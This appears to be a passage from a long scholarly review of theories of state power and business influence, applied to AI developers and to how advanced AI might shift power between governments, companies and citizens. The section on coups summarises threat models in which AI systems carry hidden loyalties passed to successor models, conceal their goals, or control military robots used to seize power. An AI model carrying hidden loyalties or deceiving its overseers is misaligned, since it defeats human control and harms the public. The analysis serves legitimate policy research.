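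Skocpol (1980), in *Political Response to Capitalist Crisis*, explains that Poulantzas thought the state unites capitalists by rising above their separate interests, while keeping workers divided by treating them as individual citizens of one nation and granting concessions that split them into competing groups. In his view, social ties between ministers and bankers make little difference to how the state does this.

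In *State, Power, Socialism* (1978), Poulantzas described the state as a condensation of the balance of forces between classes and parts of classes. Past struggles shape its institutions. A country may have a labour ministry because workers once won a fight, while its finance ministry responds mainly to banks. A dispute between two ministries can therefore be a dispute between the groups that have influence in each. If a trade ministry wanted to allow exports of advanced chips and a defence ministry wanted to ban them, Poulantzas would have looked for the firms and classes behind each position.

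In *The Capitalist State* (1970), Miliband answered the criticism of his book. He agreed that the motives of company managers are not decisive in themselves, but argued that one has to examine them to show why. He thought the same question mattered even more for senior officials. Poulantzas did not reply until 1976.

In 1977 the American sociologist Fred Block made a more damaging criticism, about what keeps the state's autonomy "relative". If the state went too far, someone would have to pull it back. Capitalists could do this only if they understood the interests of their whole class and acted together to defend them. But a class that could do that would already control the state fairly closely, and the theory would return to Miliband's original position. Block proposed a different mechanism for keeping the state within limits.

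### The investment veto

Jacobin's *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule* reprints Block's essay with a 2020 epilogue. Block argues that there is a division of labour between business people, who know their own interests but mostly don't know what keeps a social order going, and officials, who have to think about that because their jobs depend on it. Officials need economic growth, since a shrinking economy cuts tax revenue, makes borrowing harder and turns voters against them. Private investors decide how much to invest, so officials avoid policies that would alarm them, even without lobbying. This is the structural power of business, the influence firms have because governments depend on their investment, jobs and taxes.

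Block describes what happens when a left-wing government wins an election and attempts large reforms, drawing partly on Chile under Salvador Allende. Currency traders expect inflation and sell the country's money. Wages rise at the expense of profits, so firms raise their prices. Exports suffer and capital leaves. The government then controls prices, imports and currency exchange, which frightens owners further. They stop investing, unemployment rises and shops run short of goods. The government must now give up its reforms or take over private firms, a step it has not prepared its voters for. Block accepts that business people sometimes conspire against such governments, but he thinks they hardly need to, because ordinary decisions about profit have the same effect. He treats lobbying and campaign money as secondary.

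He still had to explain why states regulate business as much as they do. Part of his answer is pressure from workers. Officials under this pressure weigh the risk of alarming investors against the risk of unrest, and they know that a larger state would give them more power. They usually make concessions in whatever form businesses object to least.

Investors' veto over government policy sometimes fails. In a major war, the government controls the movement of capital and orders much of what factories make, so investors have less to threaten it with. In a depression, investment has already collapsed. Block used this to explain Roosevelt's freedom of action in 1933. Because investors had nowhere safer to put their money, Roosevelt could take the United States off the gold standard and appoint his neighbour Henry Morgenthau to run the Treasury, when other presidents would have chosen a financier.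 Politicians who merely describe competition with China over AI as an emergency do not gain wartime control over capital or production, so on Block's reasoning the veto would still hold.

Charles Lindblom, a Yale colleague of Dahl's who had written with him as a pluralist, reached a similar conclusion without Marxism. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), he argued that executives' decisions about jobs, prices and what gets built matter greatly to the public. A government can forbid executives to do things but cannot order them to invest, so it has to offer inducements. Officials come to see the needs of business as part of their own work, but a union's or a charity's request as just another demand. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business. In "The Market as Prison" (1982), he added that markets punish reform automatically, because firms cut investment and jobs simply to protect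 themselves when a law threatens profits. The damage then deters later reformers.

Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* applies Lindblom's idea to Elon Musk's dealings with the social democratic government of Brandenburg, Germany, where Tesla built a factory. Small states that rely on technology companies may be even more exposed to business pressure. Singh and Reuel report that the technology industry contributed 17.7% of Singapore's economic output in 2024, and argue that such dependence could let AI companies deter strict oversight by threatening to leave. Lindblom suggested an expensive remedy, in which governments buy off business opposition to regulation by securing companies' profits, much as the US Defense Department does for its contractors.

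AI companies also depend on the state. The New York Review of Books, in its review of Lindblom's book, highlights his rule that markets exist only under the protection of political authority. Singh and Reuel list several resources a state could withhold from an AI company, including chips, electricity and public computing capacity. A company also cannot move a finished data centre abroad, so its best threat is to build the next one there.

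A single company also has less structural power than business as a whole. Suppose a developer accounts for 2% of a country's investment and threatens to cancel all of it. If its rivals would replace three quarters of the loss, the country risks losing only 0.5% of its investment. A government can probably tolerate that loss, unless the other developers see the dispute as a warning and hold back investment too.

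In the 1980s, the American political scientist David Vogel presented evidence that is hard to reconcile with the theory that business has power over government because it controls investment. Between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, Congress passed a series of environmental, safety and consumer laws that companies opposed, although companies still controlled investment. Vogel argued that the economy had been doing well and voters took growth for granted. Block had argued that business loses power in depressions, which are nearly the opposite conditions. Both may be right, if business is weakest when its investment seems either certain or already lost.

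### The state inside capital

The political economists Jonathan Nitzan and Shimshon Bichler reject the division between state and capital found in the theories so far. In *The Capital as Power Approach* (2023), they object that mainstream economists and most of their critics treat capital as a "real" economic thing. In *Capital as power* (2012), they define it as "a symbolic quantification of power", which has little to do with machines or the labour that went into making them. An investor who buys shares buys a claim on future profits, so anything that protects or threatens those profits affects the share price.

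Nitzan and Bichler (2009) write the value of a company as

K = (E × H) / (δ × r)

where E is the profit the company will in fact earn, H is "hype", or how far investors overestimate or underestimate that profit, δ is the risk and r is the normal rate of return. A patent, a police force, a war or a safety licence can alter any of these terms. The law is therefore already in the share price, and the state is part of what investors own a claim on. Nitzan and Bichler call the result the "state of capital".

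They also argue that large owners care less about getting richer than about beating the average, and they call beating the average differential accumulation. Suppose two AI developers each earn $10 billion a year, investors judge those profits correctly, and the risk-adjusted return is 10%. Each company is worth $100 billion. A new licensing rule then costs one of them $1 billion a year and the other $4 billion. They are now worth $90 billion and $60 billion. Both have lost value, but the stronger company is now worth one and a half times as much as its rival.

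The theory of raising rivals' costs predicts that a company will back such a rule only if it expects the rule to raise its profits eventually. Nitzan and Bichler's theory implies that the company may back the rule even if it does not. Investigators could test this difference by looking for companies that knowingly supported rules that made them poorer.

Of these theories, capital as power comes closest to the claim that the state is part of the arena in which companies compete. It treats a government contract or a ban as a move in a contest between groups of owners. Nitzan and Bichler call the largest companies and the government bodies allied with them dominant capital. The theory has the advantage of matching how investors behave, since they watch courts and ministries as closely as factories because both affect share values.

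But a company's value also rises when it makes something people want, and the formula does not distinguish between profit from a better product and profit from keeping others out. Nitzan and Bichler would answer that nobody can measure what capital contributes to production except through prices, so the two cannot be separated even in principle. If so, a rising share price alone cannot show that a company has become more powerful in the ordinary sense, and researchers need other evidence of whom it can now command or exclude. The theory also explains less about officials, such as judges or generals, whose careers do not depend on any company's profits.

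### Officials with goals of their own

Theories of state autonomy start with state officials. Skocpol defines autonomy as the ability of states to form goals that do not simply reflect what any class or group in society wants. She distinguishes it from capacity, the ability to carry those goals out. Officials develop aims of their own because they face rival states abroad, have to keep order at home, and may spend whole careers in organisations with their own training and plans.

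The extreme cases are revolutions from above, in which military and civilian officials take over the state and use it to destroy an existing upper class. Ellen Kay Trimberger, whose work Skocpol discusses, studied such revolutions in Japan after 1868, Turkey under Atatürk, Egypt under Nasser and Peru after its 1968 coup. She argued that the officials could do this because they neither came from the dominant classes nor formed close ties with them once in office. Miliband also expects officials' social ties to affect policy, but Trimberger identified places where ties to the dominant classes were missing.

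The United States is a harder test, since power there is split between the federal government and the states, and between Congress, the courts and many agencies. Stephen Krasner studied American policy on raw materials abroad, where powerful companies and foreign-policy officials often disagreed. Policy departed from the companies' wishes mostly when it involved military intervention or broad ideas about America's place in the world. Krasner attributed these departures to the White House and the State Department, which were better insulated from lobbying than other parts of the government. Skocpol found this partly persuasive, but conceded that these officials might still have been serving business as a class while they refused particular companies.

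Skocpol's study of farm policy with Kenneth Finegold describes a regulator that industry captured after a period of independence, a case missing from the other theories. In the early 1930s the Department of Agriculture employed experienced planners and had good information, and it designed farm programmes that differed from what the main farm lobbies had demanded. Those programmes happened to strengthen one lobby, the American Farm Bureau Federation. After 1936 the Farm Bureau gained the dominant influence over policy and used it to stop further planning. Skocpol concluded that state autonomy can "come and go".

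She also warned against assuming that independent officials have no interests of their own. She expected their policies to strengthen the authority of the organisations they work for, so restraining a company does not necessarily disperse power.

Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, tried to reconcile the images of the state as an arena and as an actor by arguing that the state is essentially a place, and that its independence comes from being one. Societies need some binding rules, and many groups need someone to keep order, fight wars, maintain roads and money, and move resources to people who lack them. A central organisation that covers a whole territory does these jobs best. No company has that form. General Motors, Mann wrote, rules the assembly of cars, not the territory around Detroit. Groups that hand such jobs to a central body later find that body hard to control,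 and its leaders can play the groups off against one another.

Mann also separated two meanings of a strong state. Despotic power is what rulers can do without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the ability to reach into society and carry out decisions everywhere. They combine in four ways:

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
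| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic: capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: ancient Rome | Authoritarian: the Soviet Union |

Mann considered capitalist democracies strong towards individuals and feeble towards dominant groups, because they can deduct tax from almost anyone's wages, which no Roman emperor could do, but can't simply seize an opponent's property as an emperor could. Such a government might know the location of every large data centre in the country and still have to bargain with the companies that own them. Mann observed that multinational companies and banks still set much the same limits on Western governments as their predecessors had a century before, and he said he could not explain why the huge growth in infrastructural power had not altered this.

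A state can be independent of companies and still want them to be large. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, draws on international political economy to argue that governments often gain more by relying on powerful companies than by constraining them, because these companies increase national power abroad. She gives the example of the internet, which the United States could have regulated together with other countries. It preferred to leave the internet in private hands and use its own near-monopoly on information flows against those countries.

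All this assumes that one can tell where the state ends. Mitchell (1991), in *The Limits of the State*, calls the boundary elusive and porous, and argues that scholars should study how it comes to exist rather than try to define it more sharply. There are plenty of borderline cases in AI, such as a company that runs classified systems or one in which the government owns shares. If the state and a company overlap that much, it may be impossible to say which acted on the other.

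In *State Power and Class Interests*, Miliband (1983) moved towards the state-centred view without giving up his own. He responded to Skocpol's charge that Marxists cannot treat the state as having interests of its own. He proposed that in advanced capitalist countries the state and the dominant class are partners, separate forces with many links but different concerns.

### Theories that explain every outcome

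Poulantzas's theory of the state cannot predict how a government will respond to a large AI merger, because it can be made to fit any outcome. If the government allows the merger, a follower of Poulantzas can say that it has served capital. If the government blocks the merger, the follower can say that it has protected capital as a whole from one greedy member. If it nationalises both companies, the follower can say that it has headed off a revolt that might have threatened capitalism itself.

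Critics have often made this complaint. Skocpol wrote that Poulantzas's early work treats anything short of revolution as certain to stabilise the system, and that Marxists of the period ruled out many kinds of independent state action "by definitional fiat". The political philosopher Anthony de Jasay remarks in Econlib's *Inventing the State* that one can nearly always find a passage in some revered Marxist text to support "almost any stand and its contrary".

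One theory might give a 90% chance that the government treats a company leniently and a 10% chance that it cracks down, while another gives 50% to each. Lenient treatment would then favour the first theory by 0.9 to 0.5, or 1.8 times, and a crackdown would favour the second by 0.5 to 0.1, or five times. The first theory can gain support from lenient treatment because it risks losing support after a crackdown. Someone who treats either outcome as exactly what the theory predicted is in effect giving each a probability of 100%, but the probabilities of two mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 100%.

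Like Marxism, other theories of the state risk explaining any outcome after the fact. Pluralists can say after any decision that the winning side must have been stronger. Theorists of state autonomy can attribute a crackdown to national security and a subsidy to national strategy. Nitzan and Bichler can describe almost any law as a shift in the power of some group of owners.

The best reply is to say beforehand which outcomes would count against the theory, and Skocpol's study of the New Deal shows how this can work. Some historians on the left had argued that far-sighted leaders of big business designed Roosevelt's reforms to save capitalism. Skocpol reasoned that, if they were right, there would have to be a disciplined group of leading capitalists with a workable plan, most heads of large companies would have to be willing to make concessions to workers, and the opposition would have to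 come mainly from small firms.

The history of the New Deal contradicted all these claims. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let businesses fix prices and limit production largely as they wished, but it failed to bring recovery. The Wagner Act of 1935 gave workers an enforceable right to form unions, and virtually all large industrial employers opposed it. The American Liberty League, which campaigned against Roosevelt, drew its main support from interests around DuPont and General Motors. The Wagner Act did later make labour relations more stable, but Skocpol did not count this as proof of a capitalist plan, because employers had neither planned nor foreseen the benefit.

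Poulantzas does better on this test because his theory doesn't require employers to have wanted the law. But he expected the state to restore the conditions for profitable growth, and unemployment stayed extraordinarily high until the country prepared for war. His followers can reply that recovery eventually came, but he set no deadline for it, so they could give the same reply however long it took.

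Defenders also reply that such theories describe limits and were never meant to predict single decisions. Skocpol opens her 1980 essay with a passage from the historian E. P. Thompson, who thought that governing institutions usually act with considerable autonomy within limits that class power sets. This position is reasonable, and one lost merger case would not refute it. But anyone who holds it has to say where the limits are, and cannot also use the theory to explain what happens within them.

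These theories could be tested fairly specifically on AI companies. Miliband's theory would lose support if officials with no ties to the industry treated developers just as gently as officials who came from it. Block's and Lindblom's theories would be weakened if a government in peacetime kept a costly rule in place through a long fall in investment. It would count against Poulantzas if a state ruined its leading AI companies and no other part of business was better off ten years later, and against Nitzan and Bichler if the largest companies kept losing value relative to the average while no other large owners gained. Pluralism would be harder to defend if the same few companies beat organised majorities on one issue after another. State autonomy would look doubtful if security officials gave way to companies on matters they had publicly called vital.

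### Predictions in three situations

None of these theorists was writing about AI companies, so the predictions below apply their mechanisms to a new case. The theories are hardest to tell apart when companies disagree, because almost every theory is consistent with some companies losing. Their predictions differ more when a security agency turns against a single company, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic in 2026. In such a case, who benefits afterwards matters as well as who wins the dispute.

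| Theory | Firms divided against each other | Firms united against public opinion | A security agency against a firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralism (Dahl) | The larger coalition wins, and the winners change from issue to issue | The public can win if it organises and votes on the issue | The result depends on the allies each side finds in the legislature, the courts and the press |
| Shared background (Miliband) | Firms with the closest ties to officials win | Firms win and give up little | Well-connected firms settle quietly; outsiders suffer most |
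| Relative autonomy (Poulantzas) | The state imposes a compromise that keeps business as a whole profitable | The state makes concessions if unrest threatens, but leaves private ownership intact | The state may sacrifice the firm but protects the industry |
| Investment veto (Block, Lindblom) | Officials favour the firms whose investment they can least afford to lose | Firms win in normal times and may lose in a major war or a depression | The agency retreats if investors in general take fright, but not if only one firm suffers |
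| Capital as power (Nitzan and Bichler) | Each side uses the law to gain on the other, even at some cost to itself | New rules leave the largest firms' share of total profit intact | Rival firms or other large owners gain what the firm loses |
| State autonomy (Skocpol, Mann) | Officials play firms off against each other to advance their own plans | Officials prevail where they have an insulated agency with staff and a plan; elsewhere firms do | The agency usually wins on security matters and gains authority |

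## How advanced AI could change the balance between governments and companies

Dahl, Block, Mann and the other theorists of the state wrote about governments that needed large numbers of workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out their laws. Several recent writers argue that advanced AI could end this dependence on people. If they are right, the history of regulating railways, airlines and banks may be a poor guide to how governments will deal with AI companies.

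*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest argument. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. As AI replaces that labour, the systems stop needing people, and people become less able to steer them. Nobody has to plan this, because organisations that keep people in charge will tend to lose to competitors that do not. Power could become concentrated in a few companies, or even pass to AI systems that no human controls.

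In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call concentration extreme when AI lets one actor or a small group severely disempower most people, in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. People could lose political, economic, military or ideological power (influence over what others know and believe). Mann named the same four sources of power in his later work. At present they are partly separate. A rich executive, for example, commands no troops. If the same AI systems did the work in all four areas, whoever controlled them could hold all four kinds of power.

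Some of the proposed mechanisms would make governments less able to restrain companies, because officials would know too little or act too late. Others would give governments less reason to protect ordinary people.

### Supervisors with weaker tools

Regulators have always depended on companies for information, and AI could deepen that dependence. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, note that developers use new models internally for months before releasing them. When they wrote, no rule required developers to tell the public what those models could do. An auditor whose AI is weaker than the company's might miss something the company's model had hidden. If one developer pulled far ahead, it might be the only organisation able to check its own products, even those it sold to an army.

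The early internal use has been observed, but it is still unproven that auditors will fall hopelessly behind, and governments can reduce that risk by hiring specialists and buying computing power. So far they have tended to examine systems late in the process. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites a mapping project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that AI rules concentrate on deployment, operation and monitoring. By then the developer has made the main design choices, which a regulator may find hard to undo.

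### When tax comes from capital

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare a future with advanced AI to life in a rentier state, a country whose government gets most of its income from a resource such as oil. Such a government gains little by educating its people, because their work funds little of its budget. Drago and Laine expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, to have a similar effect, which they call the intelligence curse.

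If a country taxed labour income at 30% and capital income at 15%, and labour's share of all income fell from 55% to 20%, revenue from these taxes would fall from about 23% to 18% of all income.

| Per 100 units of national income | Labour earns 55 | Labour earns 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from labour | 16.5 | 6 |
| Tax from capital | 6.75 | 12 |
| Total tax | 23.25 | 18 |
| Labour's share of tax | 71% | 33% |
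| Capital's share of tax | 29% | 67% |

Capital becomes the main source of revenue although its tax rate has not changed, and total revenue falls by more than a fifth as a share of income. To make up the loss, the government would have to raise the tax rate on capital to about 21.6%, or the economy would have to grow by 29%. If a few AI developers earned half of all capital income, they would supply a third of the government's revenue, and their threats to invest elsewhere would carry more weight than any company's do now.

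All this depends on a fall in labour's share of income, which has not happened. Kulveit and colleagues themselves point out that labour has received around 60% of American income for over a century. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied an average of only 11.5% of revenue in OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies.

The political effect is also uncertain, because governments that depend on resources behave very differently. By Drago and Laine's figures, Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and the Democratic Republic of Congo about a third from mining. Norway is one of the richest and best-governed countries, while nearly three quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine also quote political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of two autocracies with similar resource income per person. Oman cut child mortality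 from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant mortality was still 109 in 2010.

Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti's finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those which were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for the established democracies where most frontier developers work. Democratic governments also look after pensioners, who pay less tax than most workers, because pensioners vote.

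Drago and Laine reply that the intelligence curse would be stronger than the oil curse. Oil runs out, so its owners have a reason to develop other industries, and they still need people to run the army and the ministries. Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers built a welfare state because they feared revolt, but a government with AI surveillance might detect a revolt before it began.

Hadshar replies that voters could keep the vote but lose most of its value. In a December 2025 interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, she described an America in which nobody has a job and the candidate who promises the best state payments wins, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government which pays everyone's income gains power over its citizens. Redistribution would therefore solve poverty but leave people more dependent on the state's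 goodwill.

### Officials, soldiers and workers who can refuse

Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can disobey, resign or talk to journalists. Workers can strike. Forethought describes three ways in which AI could remove these checks:

- Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey one person.
- Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty, so that they appear to serve their owner but follow another person's hidden aims.
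- A few people could keep the best AI for planning, hacking and weapons design to themselves.

The chief executive of an AI company could replace its researchers with AI systems that follow his orders, then tell those systems to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of models. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors. If the army years later bought robots that ran on these later models, he could order the robots to seize the government. He would not need to control the whole army, because in some past coups a few battalions were enough when other forces stayed out.

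A head of state could act more openly. As formal commander of the armed forces, a president could insist that military AI follow presidential orders. A threat of war could rush the systems into service before anyone had decided how they should handle illegal orders.

Some historical evidence supports the idea that rulers share more power when they need more people. Drago and Laine cite work by McInnes and colleagues on ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so small groups of charioteers could dominate a battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and power and wealth then became more evenly spread. Many other things changed between the two periods, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

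The coup scenarios are arguments about the future. Researchers have trained models to hide their goals as a demonstration, but Forethought wrote in April 2025 that this deception was basic and easy to discover, and that AI would need abilities far beyond those of the time to raise the risk of a coup notably. Models have improved a great deal since, but armies still consist mainly of people. Governments have yet to adopt the most useful safeguards, such as buying military AI from several independent suppliers and preventing any one person from commanding enough of it to stage a coup.

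### Persuasion and speed

Companies could also use AI to change what voters and officials think. 80,000 Hours describes lobbying campaigns that AI tailors to each member of Congress, and AI advisers whose answers slightly favour the company that built them. Hadshar worries less about the general public than about smaller groups that check the powerful, such as journalists and the Supreme Court. She expects information to come so fast that these groups will need AI to sort it.

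Experiments partly support the idea that a company could use AI persuasion to weaken regulation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat debate champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. But *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that acted more like a biased adviser, covertly arguing against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. One point could still decide a close election, but neither study shows that a company has used AI this way to weaken regulation.

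*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) warns that AGI could change society faster than political institutions can adapt. Drago and Laine cite the evaluation group METR's finding that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling every seven months. At that rate, AI could complete tasks about 11 times as long by the end of a two-year Congress as at its start. If a bill took three years to go from first draft to enforcement, the tasks could become about 35 times as long in that time.

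Lawmakers have been slow with less powerful technologies too. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recount that American authorities treat digital assets such as Bitcoin as property for tax purposes and as commodities for one regulator, while some such assets also count as securities. But a president or a ministry can act much faster than a legislature, as the Pentagon did when it blacklisted Anthropic. Rapid change may therefore shift power from Congress to the executive more than from the state to the companies.

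### A state strong enough to restrain the companies

Most remedies for company power make the state stronger, and some writers fear the state more than companies. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes two ways a free society could fail, using Thomas Hobbes's image of the state as a Leviathan. In the first, the "absent Leviathan", private groups with AGI become too powerful for the government to control. In the second, the "despotic Leviathan", the state uses AGI to watch and control its citizens. Measures to prevent the first failure can make the second more likely.

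Hadshar told Qureshi that government oversight of AI companies may make it harder for a chief executive to stage a coup, but easier for officials to abuse the companies' AI systems. Hadshar's other example was audits that check models for secret loyalties, which have a similar drawback. A well-meaning company might secretly build in a way to switch its models off if a government tried to use them to seize power, and a good audit would find and remove it.

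Mann describes capitalist democracies as having great administrative reach but little power to act without negotiation. They have to negotiate partly because people can refuse to cooperate. Drago and Laine expect AI to increase the state's reach, and Kulveit and colleagues note that an AI-equipped state might also predict protests and stop them before they had any effect. A government with these tools could restrain AI companies, but its citizens would have little means of restraining it.

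### Nationalisation or a single public project

The strongest form of state control would be to take over the frontier developers or merge their work into one public project. A weaker form would be to buy shares in the developers. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a 2025 forum post, concludes that current law seems adequate for a government to take control of AGI as a military and national security technology. It adds that informal monitoring and steering would be relatively easy and could increase as AGI got closer.

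80,000 Hours sets out the safety argument for concentration. Without competitors, a sole developer would have no commercial reason to neglect precautions. If only one actor had access to dangerous capabilities, terrorists would find it harder to use AI to make biological weapons. A public owner would also collect the profits directly, which would solve part of the tax problem.

Some American officials have wanted a central project so that the United States would build AGI first. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme to race to AGI, like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. If the government took over AI development for this reason, that would be little evidence that it wanted to spread power.

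Critics doubt that the safety gain is worth the risk. 80,000 Hours makes the safety argument but counters that regulation and international agreements could reduce the same dangers, and that competing to become the sole developer might make everyone more reckless. Drago and Laine object that if a single controller turned out to be corrupt, or a later transfer of power went wrong, nobody could put it right. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless this is necessary to reduce other risks, and to build protections against a coup into any project they centralise.

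A made-up calculation illustrates the disagreement. Suppose the leaders of any frontier project have a 5% chance of trying to seize power. If there is only one project and nobody could stop its leaders, the risk of a successful seizure is 5%. With four independent projects, the chance that at least one group tries is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. Four projects are safer only if the others, together with the government, would defeat at least about three quarters of such attempts. Someone who thinks they could should prefer several projects, while someone who expects the first mover to win should prefer one. The calculation leaves out deterrence, which favours several projects because leaders who expect to fail are less likely to try.

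Governments can also fund AI development without taking over the existing developers. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that AI could help people make biological weapons but objects to letting a handful of companies decide who may work at the frontier. He proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete with them. This would increase the number of competing developers, which nationalisation would reduce.

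### Why power may stay dispersed

Carvalho (2025), an economist at Oxford, describes the collapse of democratic institutions under AGI as a tail risk, an unlikely but very harmful outcome. 80,000 Hours also thinks extreme concentration is far from guaranteed. AI progress might slow, for example. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted progress. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) includes a future in which bottlenecks hold AI back, competitors soon catch up and governments adapt without much difficulty. But AI continued to improve quickly in 2026, so a possible slowdown is a weak safeguard.

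The leading AI companies keep changing rank, and none has yet kept a decisive lead. That could change if AI begins to do most AI research and the first company to automate it pulls away from the rest, though this is still a prediction.

Open models also spread capability. Townhall reported that they lag four months behind closed models, but that figure leaves out models that developers have not released. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before release, the real lag is seven months, the time in which METR found that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles. Open models need chips too, as Amodei pointed out. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia accounted for 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors.

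The best reason to think that governments will remain able to restrain companies is that they control territory and armed force. Once a data centre is built, it remains within reach of the government's police and army, and its owner has only lawyers and security guards to resist them. This would change only if companies gained control of military systems, as in the coup scenarios. However, the state's control of force does not protect people from the state itself.

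Courts and federalism place some limits on a president's power. A judge can block an unlawful order, and American states have their own laws, police and taxes, which a president cannot simply take over. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want to extend this approach by deliberately dividing power among the people, the state, businesses and AI systems. Preemption, in which federal law bars the states from making their own rules, would weaken the division between federal and state power. Courts also need officials who obey them and judges who understand the cases before them, so Hadshar wants several branches of government to have access to the best AI.

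Many powerful people, including politicians, military officers and the owners of other companies, would lose out if a small group took control. 80,000 Hours expects them to resist if they can tell what is happening. Anyone planning to seize power would also have to trust AI systems that might turn against them. Hadshar thinks AI could help large numbers of people organise quickly to defend themselves, although the same tools would help people planning a coup.

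## Statistical studies of business influence on policy

Political scientists and economists have tested parts of these theories by collecting hundreds or thousands of government decisions and comparing them with what companies, other groups and the public wanted. Most of their data are American, and most predate frontier AI companies. These studies are still the best guide to how often business gets the policies it wants, and so to how much influence to expect AI companies to have before examining them directly.

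### Average citizens, the affluent and organised groups

The best-known comparison is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014). Gilens and Page collected 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about whether Americans favoured a proposed change in national policy. For each change, they estimated support among people with average incomes and among the affluent (those at the 90th percentile of income). They also counted how many of the country's most powerful lobbies were for and against it, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years.

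Average citizens' support for a policy change, taken alone, predicted its adoption. But the affluent often wanted the same things, so Gilens and Page used a regression to estimate the effect of each group's support while holding the others' constant. The coefficient for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. The coefficient was 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. When they separated business groups from groups with a mass membership, the coefficients were 0.43 for business groups and 0.24 for mass-membership groups.

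Critics have mostly attacked the finding about average citizens. Winship, in *There Are Really Few Disagreements Between Classes*, points out that the preferences of middle-income and affluent citizens had a correlation of 0.78. This makes their effects hard to separate. In a regression with two predictors this correlated, the margin of error on each is about 1.6 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated (1/√(1 − 0.78²)).

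*When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, looks only at cases where most middle-income people and most rich people wanted opposite outcomes. Reason's *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy* reports that there were only 185 such cases. The rich won 98 (53%) and the middle won 87 (47%), a gap that could easily be due to chance. The Institute for Free Speech adds that the policies the rich won did not lean systematically right or left.

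Enns argues in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle class and ignored the affluent. This can happen even when the two groups differ in how strongly they support a policy, because the policies one group likes most are usually the ones the other likes most. Gilens replied that outcomes do not match the preferences of middle-income Americans closely enough to satisfy them. In *Reconsidering the Middle*, Enns responded that he had not claimed they were consistently satisfied, and agreed that "democracy by coincidence" could still be worrying. If the middle class gets the policies it wants only because the affluent want them too, it has no protection when the two groups disagree.

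The critics have shown that calling the United States an oligarchy on this evidence is an exaggeration. But their replies are about income groups and do little to weaken the result for business lobbies. That result has its own weaknesses. Gilens and Page took most of their lobbies from *Fortune* magazine's lists of the most powerful groups in Washington, and those lists favour groups with a reputation for winning. All the preferences together explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. A change that 80% of the public supported had only about a 43% chance of adoption.

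### Money and the status quo

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues looked more closely at why policy changes so little. They asked a sample of Washington lobbyists which issue they had worked on most recently, which gave them 98 issues to study. They interviewed more than 300 people involved and followed each issue for up to four years. About 60% of the campaigns to change policy failed. Differences in resources, such as money and staff, explained less than 5% of the variation in outcomes.

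One reason is that both sides often had wealthy members. A drug company might be allied with a patients' charity against an insurer, so the side with the richest member was not always much richer overall. Opponents of a change also had an easier job, since they could stop it in a committee, in either house of Congress or at the president's desk, while supporters had to get it through every stage.

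Business can have power even when it doesn't change policy. Current policy already contains what powerful groups won in earlier fights, and a company that likes current policy can win by doing nothing. In American AI policy, where Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, the bias towards the status quo helps developers who want no federal rules and hurts those who want a federal licence or want Congress to override state laws.

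In Europe, business may do worse when lawmakers are writing new rules. *Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) compared the positions of more than 1,000 companies, associations and citizen groups with the outcome of EU legislation. Citizen groups were more successful overall, though business could protect itself when few groups were in conflict or when the European Parliament had a limited role. Citizen groups may have done better partly because many EU proposals would tighten regulation. A company that turns a very strict proposal into a fairly strict law has had influence but still ends up with more regulation than it wanted.

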